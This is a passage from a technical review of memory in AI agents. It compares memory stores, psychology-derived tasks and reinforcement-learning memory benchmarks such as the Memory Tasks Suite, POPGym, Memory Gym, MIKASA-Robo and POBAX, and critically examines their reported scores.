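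Agentic Episodic Control can partly make up for a weaker model. On GoToLocal, it reached 79% with a 7-billion-parameter model, while Tree of Thoughts, which has the model explore several lines of reasoning, reached 36% with the 32-billion-parameter model. On FindObj, where the agent has to explore six rooms, the smaller model with the memory store reached 13%, compared with 20% for the larger model without it. These differences can't be attributed to the store alone, because Yang and colleagues also gave their agent the structured descriptions and the map.

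In MementoGUI, enlarging the memory controller from 2 billion to 8 billion parameters made little difference. The share of UI-Venus's actions that matched the recorded ones rose from 68.3% to 69.8% with both memory stores, and fell slightly with the within-episode store alone.

Most of MemPO's improvement came from training rather than memory. Across tests with two to ten questions, the original model's average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answers, was 11.7. Training without the memory raised the score to 30.5, and training with the memory raised it to 37.6. The memory added only 1.9 points with two questions but 13.1 with ten, where the full history becomes very long. It also reduced the number of tokens by 73%. Both trained models had first imitated examples from GPT-4.1, a stronger model, which probably contributed to both scores.

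The Coding Agent Memory Gym comparison is the hardest to interpret, because training also makes the model better at shopping, programming and research. On software repair, AgeMem almost never used its memory tools but still scored 26.6%, the same as the agent with files. The shopping tasks are better evidence about memory, because the environment clears the conversation between purchases that depend on one another. The agent with files scored 97.1% on these tasks, and AgeMem scored 16.7%. CompactionRL, which relies on summaries, scored 97.5%, so a good summary worked as well as files.

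Stored text can also pass a stronger model's abilities to a weaker one. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a store that Gemini 3 Pro had built during ten passes through Humanity's Last Exam. Qwen's score on the exam rose from 15.0% to 53.1% with no change to its weights, but the store contained Gemini's attempts at the same questions.

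## Memory tasks taken from psychology and how agents scored

Shopping and software repair require many abilities, so a higher score on them may have little to do with memory. Psychologists face the same problem when they test people. In an example from DeepMind's *Open-sourcing Psychlab*, a shopper who comes home without an item on the list may have forgotten it or may have missed it on the shelf. To separate such explanations, psychologists use small, artificial tasks that depend mainly on one ability. Around 2018, researchers at DeepMind began giving versions of these tasks to reinforcement-learning agents.

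### Cards, water mazes and a T-maze

Wayne and colleagues tested MERLIN on the children's game of finding pairs. Eight pairs of handwritten characters lie face down on a 4-by-4 grid. Each move, the agent turns over one card, which then flips back, and it earns a point if it turns over two matching cards consecutively. The game slightly rotates, shifts and enlarges the picture each time, so the agent can't match cards pixel by pixel. An episode has 24 moves, just enough for a player with perfect memory, who needs 16 moves to see every card and at most 8 more to go back to the first card of each pair.

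MERLIN learned to play optimally. In one game, it turned over a card on its fifth move, retrieved the record of an earlier card with the same character, and turned that card over on its sixth. RL-MEM failed even though its 40 slots were enough for the game's 24 moves. RL-LSTM, a similar agent without slots, failed too.

Researchers still use card grids to test memory. *Composition of Memory Experts for Diffusion World Models* (2026) tests a video generator on a grid of 16 cards. The generator receives footage in which each line of cards appears and disappears in turn, then has to redraw the cards. It redrew 79.2% of them correctly, compared with 13% for a standard model. This version tests only recall, because the generator doesn't choose which card to turn over.

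The three water mazes come from a standard test of spatial memory in rats, in which the animal swims around a pool until it finds a platform hidden under the surface. MERLIN's mazes are round arenas with different wall colours and paintings on the walls as landmarks, and each has an invisible platform at a random position. When the agent finds the platform, it collects five points and reappears at a random position in one of the three mazes. It has to remember the three platform positions over six minutes without confusing them. MERLIN searched widely on its first visit to each maze and went more or less directly to the platform on later visits. RL-LSTM and RL-MEM did much worse.

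In the reward valuation task, the agent enters an arena with eight kinds of object. Each kind is worth either 2 points or −1, and the agent can find out which only by eating one. Once it has eaten all the good objects, the same eight kinds reappear in new positions. The values change with every episode, so values learned in earlier episodes don't help. MERLIN learned to try the objects quickly and to remember their values. Shortly before it ate an object, it read mostly from records of the same kind of object, even though the object was now in a different place.

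Wayne and colleagues also had agents find a goal in randomly generated mazes as many times as they could in 90 seconds. In the largest mazes, MERLIN reached it 24 times, while RL-LSTM and RL-MEM each reached it 11 times. Two professional game testers, who had 15 minutes to practise, averaged 19. RL-MEM and RL-LSTM had equal scores on all four versions of the task, so slots trained only by reward did not measurably improve performance.

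The last of these tasks tests latent learning. Psychologists found that rats can learn the layout of a maze while exploring it without a reward, and use that knowledge later when there is food to find. MERLIN's version has three phases:

- The agent collects apples in a T-shaped maze. There is a different object in the room at the end of each arm, but the agent can't collect either of them.
- It walks down a long corridor, collecting more apples.
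- It returns to the T-maze, where both rooms now have closed doors. A glass box contains a copy of one of the two objects. The agent can open only one door, and earns 10 points if it finds the matching object and −3 if it finds the other.

MERLIN learned to choose the right door, while RL-LSTM and RL-MEM chose at random. When MERLIN saw the glass box, its policy read most strongly from a record of the same object from the first phase.

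This task is easier than the rat experiments in one respect. MERLIN met the same three phases throughout its training, so its policy could learn that the objects would matter later, whereas a rat in an empty maze can't know that a test will follow. MERLIN still had to record the objects without any learning signal from the final choice, because the corridor took longer to cross than the truncation window.

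### A psychology laboratory for agents

*Psychlab* (Leibo, de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, 2018) sets up a testing room inside DeepMind Lab, the 3D game world that Wayne and colleagues also used. The agent stands in front of a large virtual monitor and answers by looking in a particular direction. People can take the same tests with a mouse.

The agents in these tests don't understand instructions, so they have to learn the rules from reward, as laboratory monkeys do. This takes far longer than the hour or so a human experiment usually lasts. Leibo and colleagues warn that monkeys and agents may come to rely on learning processes too slow to affect human results.

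One of their tests is change detection, a standard measure of how much people can hold in visual working memory. The monitor displays several coloured shapes, removes them, and after a delay displays either the same shapes or a set with one feature changed. UNREAL, a strong agent of the time that had an LSTM but no slots, performed at chance for every delay and number of shapes.

This failure may not come from poor memory. UNREAL also failed to learn to judge which way most of the dots in a cloud were moving, a task that requires hardly any memory. On another test, its visual acuity was worse than a person's at the same image resolution. The human scores came from a single person, one of the paper's authors.

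### Thirteen tasks with holdout levels

Faulkner and colleagues tested the Memory Recall Agent on a set of 13 tasks, the Memory Tasks Suite. Four of them take place in PsychLab:

- **Arbitrary visuomotor mapping:** The agent sees an image and a green box that indicates where to look. When the image returns later in the episode, there is no green box, so the agent has to remember the direction.
- **Continuous recognition:** The agent sees a series of images and has to indicate whether each one has already appeared in the episode.
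- **Change detection:** The agent sees two patterns, one after the other, and has to indicate whether they differ.
- **What Then Where:** The agent sees a handwritten digit, and later four different digits at the four edges of the screen. The digits then disappear, and the agent has to look to where the original digit was.

Wayne and colleagues had already used the first of these tasks. Their version starts with one image and adds another each time the agent gives enough correct answers in a row. MERLIN made almost no errors and did better than the human subject, who had designed the task. They then tested it, without further training, on groups of coloured shapes and letters instead of photographs. Its accuracy fell as the number of images grew, but it still remembered more images than the human did.

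Four more tasks in the suite are versions of spot the difference. In the basic version, the agent walks through a room with two coloured blocks, waits in a corridor and enters a second room, where it has to choose the block that has changed colour. In this version, the agent can easily walk through the first room without looking at the blocks. In the passive version, the blocks stand beside the entrance to the corridor, so the agent always sees them. Another version has up to seven blocks, and in the last version the blocks differ in how they move.

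In the four navigation tasks, the agent has to reach a goal as often as possible and starts from a random place after each success. The goal stays in place throughout the episode and is visible in two tasks and invisible in the other two. The hardest arena is empty, so the agent can orient itself only by the sky.

The last task is transitive inference. *Memory Tasks Suite*, a website by Fortunato, Tan and colleagues, gives an example with five objects, A to E, in increasing order of value. The agent sees the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE in random order and has to pick the more valuable object in each before it can go on. It then has to choose between B and D, which it has never seen together. Each was the better object in one pair and the worse in another, so the agent can't choose correctly just by counting how often each was better.

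The final choice is always between the second-lowest and the second-highest object, so the agent only has to remember which of the two lost to an object that never lost. In the example, D lost to E, and E never lost. This shortcut also works with eight objects, so a longer chain gives the agent more to remember without requiring a longer inference.

Faulkner and colleagues trained the agents on a small and a large version of each task, then tested them on two holdout levels. One was meant to be medium-sized (interpolation), and the other was larger than anything in training (extrapolation).

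| Task | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation | Also new in both tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor mapping, continuous recognition | 50 trials | 40 trials | 75 trials | Images |
| Change detection | Delays of 2–8 or 64–128 | 16–32 | 130–250 | Colours |
| What Then Where | Delays of 4–8 or 32–128 | 16–64 | 132–256 | Digits |
| Spot the difference: basic, passive and motion | 0 or 10 seconds in the corridor | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | Colours or movements |
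| Spot the difference: many blocks | 2–3 or 5–6 blocks | 4 blocks | 7 blocks | Colours |
| Navigation, except the maze | 10 × 10 or 20 × 20 arena | 15 × 15 | 25 × 25 | Goal positions |
| Transitive inference | 5 or 7 objects | 6 objects | 8 objects | Colours |

This design is stricter than testing agents on the levels they trained on, which was common at the time. But each holdout level changes both the size and the material, so a lower score could come from either. Faulkner and colleagues did not report scores that would have separated the two, for example on familiar sizes with new colours. In visuomotor mapping and continuous recognition, the interpolation level has 40 trials, fewer than the 50 in both training versions.

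The paper gives the delays in change detection and What Then Where in seconds, but that unit must be wrong. Judging by the scores, a change detection episode has about 50 trials. With delays of at least 130 seconds, these would take nearly two hours, but an episode lasts at most five minutes. The true delays must have been much shorter, so the record of the first pattern may still have been in the agent's slots when the second appeared.

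### Average scores for each combination of components

The full Memory Recall Agent combines an LSTM, slots and contrastive prediction, which trains the agent to predict what it will see next. Faulkner and colleagues compared it with eight simpler or modified versions. Some of these replace the LSTM with a feedforward network, which keeps nothing from one step to the next. The table gives average scores as a percentage of human performance.

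| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM + slots + contrastive prediction (full agent) | 92.9 | 56.2 | 52.6 |
| LSTM + slots + reconstruction | 82.2 | 54.2 | 51.4 |
| LSTM + slots | 78.7 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| LSTM + contrastive prediction | 77.6 | 42.7 | 37.7 |
| LSTM | 73.0 | 40.2 | 35.6 |
| Feedforward + slots + reconstruction | 63.1 | 45.4 | 45.4 |
| Feedforward + slots + contrastive prediction | 62.6 | 45.4 | 41.3 |
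| Feedforward + slots | 42.3 | 27.8 | 27.0 |
| Feedforward | 33.9 | 23.0 | 19.7 |

In training, adding slots to the LSTM raised the average by 5.7 points, and adding contrastive prediction raised it by 4.6. Adding both raised it by 19.9, almost twice the sum of the separate gains. On the extrapolation levels, slots alone raised the average by 10.2 points and contrastive prediction alone by only 2.1.

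The percentages are less impressive than they look, because of where the scale starts. Faulkner and colleagues compute them from the agent's reward $R$ as

$$100 \times \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{human}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{random}}$ is the reward of an agent that takes random actions and hardly ever completes a trial. An agent that has learned to answer but remembers nothing can score far higher. In change detection, the feedforward agent without slots was right about half the time, as expected from guessing, which counts as 55% of human performance. In the motion version of spot the difference, the full agent's 0.47 is also no better than guessing between two blocks, but counts as 46%. The last row of the table is therefore a better baseline than zero.

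How the averages were calculated is also unclear. The plain mean of the full agent's 13 training scores is about 129%, or 88% if each score is capped at human level, and neither matches the reported 92.9%. The averages can be used to rank the agents roughly, but the scores on individual tasks are more informative.

### What helped on each task

The next table gives training scores for some of the tasks. The PsychLab scores are out of 50, and those for spot the difference are out of 1.

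| Task | No memory | LSTM | LSTM + slots | LSTM + contrastive | Full agent | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visuomotor mapping | 25.9 | 33.4 | 50.0 | 30.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Continuous recognition | 26.9 | 27.1 | 42.2 | 26.3 | 49.9 | 49.4 |
| Change detection | 26.4 | 26.4 | 26.2 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 47.6 |
| What Then Where | 12.7 | 37.2 | 26.2 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 50.0 |
| Spot the difference, basic | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
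| Spot the difference, passive | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Spot the difference, many blocks | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Invisible goal with buildings | 9.3 | 27.2 | 30.2 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 17.4 |

The slots made the clearest difference in visuomotor mapping. An agent with no memory scores 25.9 because the green box shows the answer the first time each image appears. The LSTM scored only 7.5 points more, while the LSTM with slots made no mistakes. With new images and 75 trials, the full agent still scored 74.3, while the LSTM scored 32.3, slightly less than the agent with no memory. This task and continuous recognition are the two that an agent can solve by matching single images.

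Slots alone did not improve scores on change detection, and contrastive prediction accounted for nearly all of the gain. This also helps explain why UNREAL failed a similar test. An LSTM can evidently retain a pattern long enough to compare it with another, but it did not learn to do so from reward alone. Contrastive prediction may help because an agent that remembers the first pattern can better predict the second, which is often the same.

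The LSTM agent needed both slots and contrastive prediction to do well on basic spot the difference. With only one of them, it did little better than chance. The LSTM scored 0.95 in the passive version, where it always sees the blocks, so it could already remember the colours. It probably failed in the basic version because it had not learned to look at the blocks, much like the agents that failed to look for the coloured square in Active Visual Match. Perhaps the two additions together made the agent more likely to benefit when it happened to look at the blocks, so that training could reinforce looking.

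The LSTM was not essential for the basic version. A feedforward network with slots and contrastive prediction scored 0.93 in training, slightly more than the full agent. On the holdout levels it scored 0.71 and 0.69, below the full agent's 0.81 and 0.78. In the passive version, the plain LSTM did at least as well as the full agent on both holdout levels.

In What Then Where, every addition to the LSTM lowered its score. One possible reason is that the training episodes use only five digits, so the slots fill with records of earlier trials in which the same digit was somewhere else, and a search by similarity can easily return one of these. But contrastive prediction lowered the score by the same amount without any slots, so confusion between records can't be the whole explanation. Results also varied widely between runs for the modified agents and hardly at all for the plain LSTM, so some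 of the modified agents may have failed to learn the task. Even the LSTM scored only 17.5 on the extrapolation level, where guessing gives about 12.5.

With many blocks, the full agent scored 0.69 in training but only 0.27 with four blocks in new colours and 0.10 with seven. Picking a block at random would score 0.25 and 0.14, respectively. The agent had apparently learned nothing it could apply to new colours and a new number of blocks.

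The navigation tasks account for about four-fifths of the full agent's drop in score between training and interpolation when each score is capped at human level. In the arena with buildings and an invisible goal, the full agent's score fell from 30.5 to 2.4, close to the 1.8 scored by the agent with no memory.

This is weak evidence of a memory problem. In training, the goal was always in the north-west or south-east quarter of the arena, and in the holdout levels it was in one of the other two. An agent that has learned to search only the familiar quarters will rarely find the goal, so it has no position to remember. Once the full agent had found the goal, its routes back got shorter over the episode, as they would if it remembered the position.

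### Few runs and few human trials

Faulkner and colleagues trained each agent only three times per task, which is too few to settle the smaller differences. On the extrapolation levels, the full agent averaged 52.6 with a standard error of 6.5, and the version with reconstruction averaged 51.4 with a standard error of 4.9. In the task with many blocks, the plain LSTM averaged 0.52 with a standard error of 0.20, so its runs must have differed widely. The large effects, such as those of slots in visuomotor mapping and of contrastive prediction in change detection, are many times their standard errors.

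The human scores are even less certain, because most come from only five attempts per level. In transitive inference, people averaged 5.4 on the short chain and 6.6 on the long one, with standard errors of more than 2. The full agent's score of 10.3 therefore counts as far above human level, but a few more human attempts could change that comparison considerably. In the largest empty arena, people found the invisible goal in three of ten attempts, so one more success would have raised the human score by a third.

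The agents also did not have an equal chance of scoring well. Faulkner and colleagues used the same settings for every version on a given task, choosing them to suit as many versions as possible. They spent the most effort tuning for the PsychLab tasks and used their first guesses for many of the others. A low score may therefore mean that the settings were wrong for that version, especially if it includes the reconstruction loss, which was not tuned.

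They also took each agent's holdout scores from the moment in training when its average reward peaked. A peak is partly luck, so the training scores are somewhat too high and the drop to the holdout levels looks larger than it is. The holdout scores are not inflated, because they were not used to choose that moment. *RecallFlow* (2026), a study of memory in robots, is less careful. It reports each policy's best result from several points in training, all measured on the same 100 test episodes, so luck on those episodes directly raises the reported score.

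### Later agents and newer tests

Published scores for later agents on the suite are hard to find, if there are any. The tasks are available, and DeepMind (2020) cites the suite as an example of packaging environments in a ready-to-run form so that other researchers can verify results. But Lampinen and colleagues tested HCAM on the ballet, hidden objects and other tasks instead, so it is unclear whether HCAM or a transformer would do any better with seven blocks in new colours.

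Researchers still borrow memory tasks from psychology. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) has 43 tasks in which a model compares realistic images by category, identity or position. In some, two comparisons overlap, so the model must remember one image while comparing two others.

*Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) gives language models ten memory tasks, such as repeating a list of digits forwards or backwards. It compares the distribution of the models' scores with that of people's scores, using new human data collected for all ten tasks. The purpose is to test whether a model remembers and forgets as people do, so a perfect score can count against it.

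## Benchmarks that control how long and how much an agent must remember

The holdout levels of the Memory Tasks Suite change several things at once, which makes a low score hard to explain. A T-maze is simple enough for researchers to change one thing at a time. At the start of a corridor, the agent sees a cue showing whether to turn left or right at the far end. By the time it gets there, the cue is out of sight. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) traces the reinforcement-learning version to Bram Bakker, who used it in 2001 to test long-term recall in agents with LSTMs. The corridor with the coloured panel is a T-maze with two doors in place of the turn.

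Even this task mixes three demands: how long ago the cue appeared, how much the agent must remember (here a single bit), and how long after an action its reward arrives. A longer corridor usually means both an older cue and a later reward. An agent that fails in a longer corridor may have forgotten the cue or may never have learned which actions to take.

### Measuring the length of a task

Ni, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, defined the two lengths separately. The memory length of a policy is the smallest number $n$ for which the last $n$ observations, with the actions between them, determine its choice as well as the whole history does:

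$$\pi(a_t \mid h_{1:t}) = \pi(a_t \mid h_{t-n+1:t})$$

They define memory lengths for a task's rewards and observations in the same way, as the number of recent steps needed to predict what comes next. They prove that every task has an optimal policy whose memory length is no greater than the larger of these two. This bound is useful because a task's rules specify its rewards and observations, while its optimal policy may be unknown.

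The credit-assignment length is the time it takes for a good action to pay off. Let $G_n(h_t, a)$ be the expected sum of the next $n$ rewards if the agent takes action $a$ now and then follows its policy. The length at that moment is the smallest $n$ for which

$$G_n(h_t, a^*) > G_n(h_t, a')$$

where $a^*$ is a best action and $a'$ is any action that is not. A policy's credit-assignment length is the largest value over all the situations it gets into, and a task's is the smallest value among its optimal policies.

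In Ni and colleagues' Passive T-Maze with a 100-step corridor, the agent sees the cue at step 1, reaches the junction at step 101 and receives a reward of 1 for the correct turn. It loses 0.01 for every step on which it is behind schedule. The memory length is 101 because, at the junction, the agent needs its last 101 observations to include the cue. The credit-assignment length is only 1 because the penalty for a delay and the reward for the correct turn both come immediately.

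In the Active T-Maze, the agent starts one step to the right of the cue and has to step left to see it. An agent that skips the cue and heads straight for the junction collects the same rewards for 101 steps as one that looks. Their rewards differ only at step 102, when the agent that skipped the cue has to guess, so the credit-assignment length is 102.

*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* uses a single measure, the correlation horizon $\xi$. If an event begins at step $t_e$ and lasts for $\Delta t$ further steps, and the agent needs it at step $t_r$, then

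$$\xi = t_r - t_e - \Delta t + 1$$

In the passive maze this gives $101 - 1 - 0 + 1 = 101$, the same as the memory length. If the cue stayed in view for the first five steps, $\Delta t$ would be 4 and the horizon 97. The task tests short-term memory if $\xi \le K$ and long-term memory if $\xi > K$, where $K$ is the agent's context length, the number of steps it can process at once. With a horizon of 101, a transformer with a context of 101 steps needs only short-term memory, but one with a context of 100 would need some other way to retain the cue.

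The correlation horizon can't separate the active maze from the passive one, because the paper deliberately treats memory and credit assignment as a single ability. Neither measure covers the amount of information, as Ni and colleagues acknowledge of theirs. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, supply a simple bound for that. If the junction has $B$ equally likely branches, the view there gives no hint, and the agent's memory can take $M$ different values, then

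$$P(\text{correct}) \le \min(1, M/B)$$

With 16 branches, an agent whose memory has only four possible values can choose correctly at most 25% of the time. Choosing reliably takes four bits. The table shows how the memory demands vary independently.

| Version of the 100-step maze | Correlation horizon | Credit-assignment length | Bits to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue at the start, penalties for delay | 101 | 1 | 1 |
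| Cue at the start, reward only for the turn | 101 | 101 | 1 |
| Cue one step behind the start, penalties for delay | 101 | 102 | 1 |
| 16 branches, penalties for delay | 101 | 1 | 4 |

Ni and colleagues classify Bakker's original maze as requiring both long memory and long credit assignment. They classify spot the difference and the goal navigation tasks from the Memory Tasks Suite the same way, which is consistent with the LSTM agent's failure in the basic version of spot the difference.

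### Longer memory without longer credit assignment

Ni and colleagues trained agents with either an LSTM or a small transformer, ten times per setting. In the Passive T-Maze, the transformer solved the task at every length from 50 to 1,500 steps. The LSTM began to fail at 250 steps, where it earned less than the 0.5 that an agent can get by walking to the junction and guessing.

When the cue was moved one step behind the start, both networks failed at a length of 250. The transformer still reached the junction and could evidently remember a cue for much longer than that, so it had failed to learn the initial step to the left. It did better than the LSTM at lengths of about 100, and extra layers helped up to that length but not beyond it. Results on a grid-world version of Key-to-Door with images followed the same pattern. Transformers therefore improved memory a great deal, but they improved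 credit assignment only over moderate delays.

In the record result, the agent learned to find one bit among 1,500 steps, but the transformer's context covered the whole episode, so the task tested only short-term memory by the definition in *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*. The agent also did much worse on a grid-world version of Passive Visual Match. Once the colour lay more than 120 steps back, its success rate was close to the one in three expected from guessing, though it collected more apples than the LSTM.

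### How agents score without remembering

A task can have a long delay without requiring the agent to remember anything for that long. In Repeat First, the agent sees one of four values at the first step and earns a reward at every later step for naming it. Episodes last up to 831 steps, but Ni and colleagues estimate the optimal policy's memory length at 2. An agent that was right at one step can repeat its last action at the next.

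Agents can also use their surroundings to reduce what they have to remember. *Memory Gym* (Pleines, Pallasch and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work showing that agents in DeepMind Lab can navigate by the picture of the sky. In mazes, an agent can follow the wall. In *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023), a network with no memory got the highest score on almost all the navigation tasks. Another memoryless network, which was given the current step number, nearly solved the easy version of pole balancing with the positions hidden, although the step number does not reveal where the pole is.

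When delays vary, an agent can score well even if its context is too short for the longest ones. *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* describes a transformer agent tested on MiniGrid-Memory, a grid-world T-maze. With horizons between 7 and 22 steps, the agent had a high success rate whether its context was 22 steps or 14. When every episode had a horizon of 22, the agent with the shorter context failed. If horizons from 7 to 22 were equally common, an agent that solved only the mazes with horizons up to 14 and guessed in the rest would be right 75% of the time.

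The same paper compares a transformer and an LSTM that learned the T-maze by imitation. The transformer solved corridors up to the length it had trained on and failed on longer ones. The LSTM succeeded in corridors much longer than those it had trained on, but it was harder to train. At a training length of 300 it scored 0.87, while the transformer scored perfectly, and at 600 its score collapsed. The comparison between the two networks therefore depends on whether the test includes corridors longer than the context.

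An agent that guesses at a T-junction is right half the time, so its success rate needs to be compared with a memoryless agent's. Even that comparison can mislead. Tao and colleagues trained agents to control simulated bodies while hiding either the positions or the velocities of the joints. On two of the bodies, recurrent agents with the velocities hidden did better than memoryless agents that received both. Remembering past steps can't provide more useful information than the full state, so the recurrent network must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making learning easier.

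### POPGym: many kinds of task, thirteen memories

POPGym varies the kind of task, with 15 small tasks that each have three levels of difficulty. It uses short lists of numbers instead of images so that most agents train within two hours. Some tasks are diagnostic, such as naming the value from $k$ steps ago. Others are games with a hidden board, like Battleship and the pairs game that Wayne and colleagues gave MERLIN. The rest involve control, noisy observations or mazes.

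Morad and colleagues used PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, to train each of 13 models three times at each level of each task. Scores range from −1 to 1.

| Model | All tasks | Without mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent unit | 0.349 | 0.326 |
| Independently recurrent network | 0.259 | 0.302 |
| LSTM | 0.255 | 0.294 |
| Elman network, a simple recurrent network from 1990 | 0.249 | 0.224 |
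| Last few observations side by side | 0.190 | 0.177 |
| Fast autoregressive transformer | 0.138 | 0.202 |
| No memory | 0.067 | −0.010 |
| Differentiable neural computer | 0.065 | 0.016 |
| S4D, a state-space model | −0.180 | −0.119 |

The older recurrent networks beat newer designs that outperform them in supervised learning. The lowest scores in the table are harder to interpret, because S4D often crashed during training and, according to Morad and colleagues, probably needs more tuning. The training algorithm may also have limited the other models' scores. All 13 models, including the memoryless one, earned almost the same reward on Battleship and on Autoencode, in which the agent watches a shuffled deck and then has to reproduce it.

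Autoencode also has mixed delays. According to *Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents*, the horizons on the easy level run from 2 to 104 steps, because the agent reproduces the last card first. A transformer with a context of 52 steps could get 26 of the 52 cards right without long-term memory.

### Memory Gym: tasks that grow until the agent fails

A task of fixed length can't distinguish between two agents that both solve it. Pleines and colleagues therefore gave their three tasks endless versions, which become harder for as long as the agent succeeds:

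- In **Mortar Mayhem**, the agent sees a series of movement commands and then carries them out in order. The endless version adds one command per round, and the agent has to repeat the whole list each time.
- In **Mystery Path**, it follows an invisible path and goes back to the beginning whenever it steps off.
- In **Searing Spotlights**, it collects coins in the dark and avoids moving lights, usually without seeing its own position.

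The tasks differ in how much the agent must retrieve. *Towards General Purpose Robots at Scale* (2025) lists the past observations that an expert would mark as necessary for each decision. In Mortar Mayhem, this is only the observation that showed the command, which suits a memory that looks up single records. In Searing Spotlights, the agent needs its starting position and every action since. A recurrent state can keep a running estimate of the position, but a memory of separate records has to combine all of those records.

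Pleines and colleagues compared a gated recurrent unit with a Transformer-XL, running each five times. On the fixed-length tasks, the transformer completed 99% of the work on average when it also had to reconstruct its observations, and 56% when it did not. The recurrent agent completed about 82% either way. In the endless versions the order reversed:

| Endless task | Gated recurrent unit | Transformer-XL |
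|---|---|---|
| Mortar Mayhem, commands executed | 115 | 17 |
| Mystery Path, tiles reached | 26 | 20 |
| Searing Spotlights, coins collected | 23.9 | 6.7 |

The figure of 115 must count every command the agent executed, including repeats, rather than the length of the list it remembered. Executing one command takes about 24 steps, so repeating a growing list until it reached 115 commands would take some 160,000 steps, but the recurrent agent's episodes lasted a little over 3,000. Counting repeats puts the longest list at about 15 commands for the recurrent agent and 6 for the transformer. The recurrent agent still has a clear lead, but the transformer had remembered all ten commands on the fixed-length version.

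Pleines and colleagues could not fully explain the transformer's decline. Its context could cover 766 steps and its episodes lasted about 400, so the cue was still within its context. Larger networks did not close the gap. Training the transformer to predict its next target position, with labels from the environment, raised its score from 16 to 36, and combining this with other changes raised it to 47, so the network could evidently hold more commands than it had learned to keep. One possible cause is that the cached vectors were out of date, because earlier versions of the network had produced them. The Memory Recall Agent's stored states go out of date for the same reason.

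### MIKASA-Robo: what a robot arm has to remember

MIKASA-Robo varies the type of memory and the number of things to remember. *Memory, Benchmark & Robots* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2025) divides the benchmark's 32 tasks for a simulated robot arm into memory for objects, memory for places, memory for order, and capacity. In one task, a coloured cube is visible for five steps, the table is empty for the next five, and then three, five or nine cubes appear. The arm has to touch the cube with the original colour. In another, a ball disappears under one of three mugs.

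To show that the tasks are solvable, Cherepanov and colleagues gave a memoryless agent the full state, including the hidden information, and it succeeded every time. With camera images and frequent rewards, an LSTM agent did better than a memoryless one when there were three colours, but both had success rates near zero with five or nine. With a reward only at the end, neither succeeded even with three. The delay is the same for any number of colours, and remembering one of nine colours takes only about 3.2 bits, against 1.6 for one of three, so the agents probably failed to learn which details of the image to keep.

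Agents, including two transformers, that learned from 1,000 successful recordings per task also failed most of the tasks. None of these agents solved the tasks that test capacity or order.

Cherepanov and colleagues then fine-tuned large models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The table gives the success rate in percent over 100 attempts. The chance row assumes the arm always touches one of the objects.

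| Model | Ball under mugs | 3 colours | 5 colours | 9 colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 33 | 33 | 20 | 11 |
| Octo, sees the last 10 steps | 46 | 45 | 17 | 11 |
| OpenVLA, plans 4 actions at a time | 12 | 21 | 9 | 8 |
| OpenVLA, plans 8 actions at a time | 47 | 59 | 16 | 6 |
| SpatialVLA, plans 4 actions at a time | 23 | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| π0, plans 4 actions at a time | 33 | 35 | 22 | 15 |

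OpenVLA has no memory of earlier steps, but it did much better on the two easiest tasks when it planned eight actions at once. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that a long plan, made while the cue is visible, can replace memory. This makes sense for the mugs, since the arm can start moving towards the right one before the ball disappears, and its position then shows where it was going. The explanation is less convincing for the colours, because an eight-action plan made at the first step ends before the choices appear. The advantage disappears with five or more colours, which is a good reason to include several levels of difficulty.

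### POBAX: a gap that memory could close

Tao and colleagues included a task in POBAX only if an agent that receives more of the hidden state clearly outscores one that receives less, with the algorithm and network otherwise the same. They call such a task memory-improvable. In their version of Battleship, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. The ceiling is the average score of an optimal player that keeps track of every shot, and an agent with a good memory should approach it.

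The choice of ceiling matters because an agent that could see the enemy's ships would also outscore one that couldn't, but no memory of past shots can fully close that gap. A gap is therefore necessary for a good memory test but not sufficient. The gap also depends on settings unrelated to memory. In a maze task, running 256 copies of the environment in parallel instead of 64 improved the results considerably with the same total amount of experience. Tao and colleagues therefore recommend fixed settings for each task.

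POBAX includes a T-maze as a basic check, as well as larger tasks: mazes, Battleship, a rover that must test rocks with an unreliable sensor, simulated bodies with hidden positions or only a camera image, and a survival game with the inventory hidden. It leaves out tasks like Autoencode, which Tao and colleagues regard as pure tests of memory length. They tested a recurrent PPO agent, the same agent with an additional loss designed for hidden state, and a Transformer-XL, each 30 times. All three did better than a memoryless agent and worse than one given more information. Tao and colleagues dropped a third maze as too hard for all three, partly because the agents rarely found the goal.

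### When poor exploration looks like poor memory

An agent can't remember a cue it has never looked at. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, measured how much this affects memory scores. They trained five networks with memory and one without, ten times each, with and without a bonus for visiting unfamiliar situations. The main bonus, called E3B, is

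$$b_t = f_t^\top A_t^{-1} f_t, \qquad A_t = \lambda I + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} f_k f_k^\top$$

Here $f_t$ is a vector of features of the observation at step $t$, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant. If every square in a grid had its own feature, the bonus for a square visited $n$ times before would be $1/(n+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, that is 10 on the first visit, 0.91 on the second and 0.48 on the third. The counts reset each episode. The bonus depends on a record of the episode, but the agent can't read that record when it acts.

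The three tasks were a grid version of Mystery Path, MiniGrid-Memory with a 3-by-3-square view, and a shorter Autoencode with ten symbols. The table gives success rates in percent, first without the bonus and then with it.

| Network | Mystery Path | MiniGrid-Memory | Ten symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated recurrent unit | 14 → 18 | 50 → 92 | 90 → 90 |
| LSTM | 14 → 17 | 50 → 98 | 91 → 93 |
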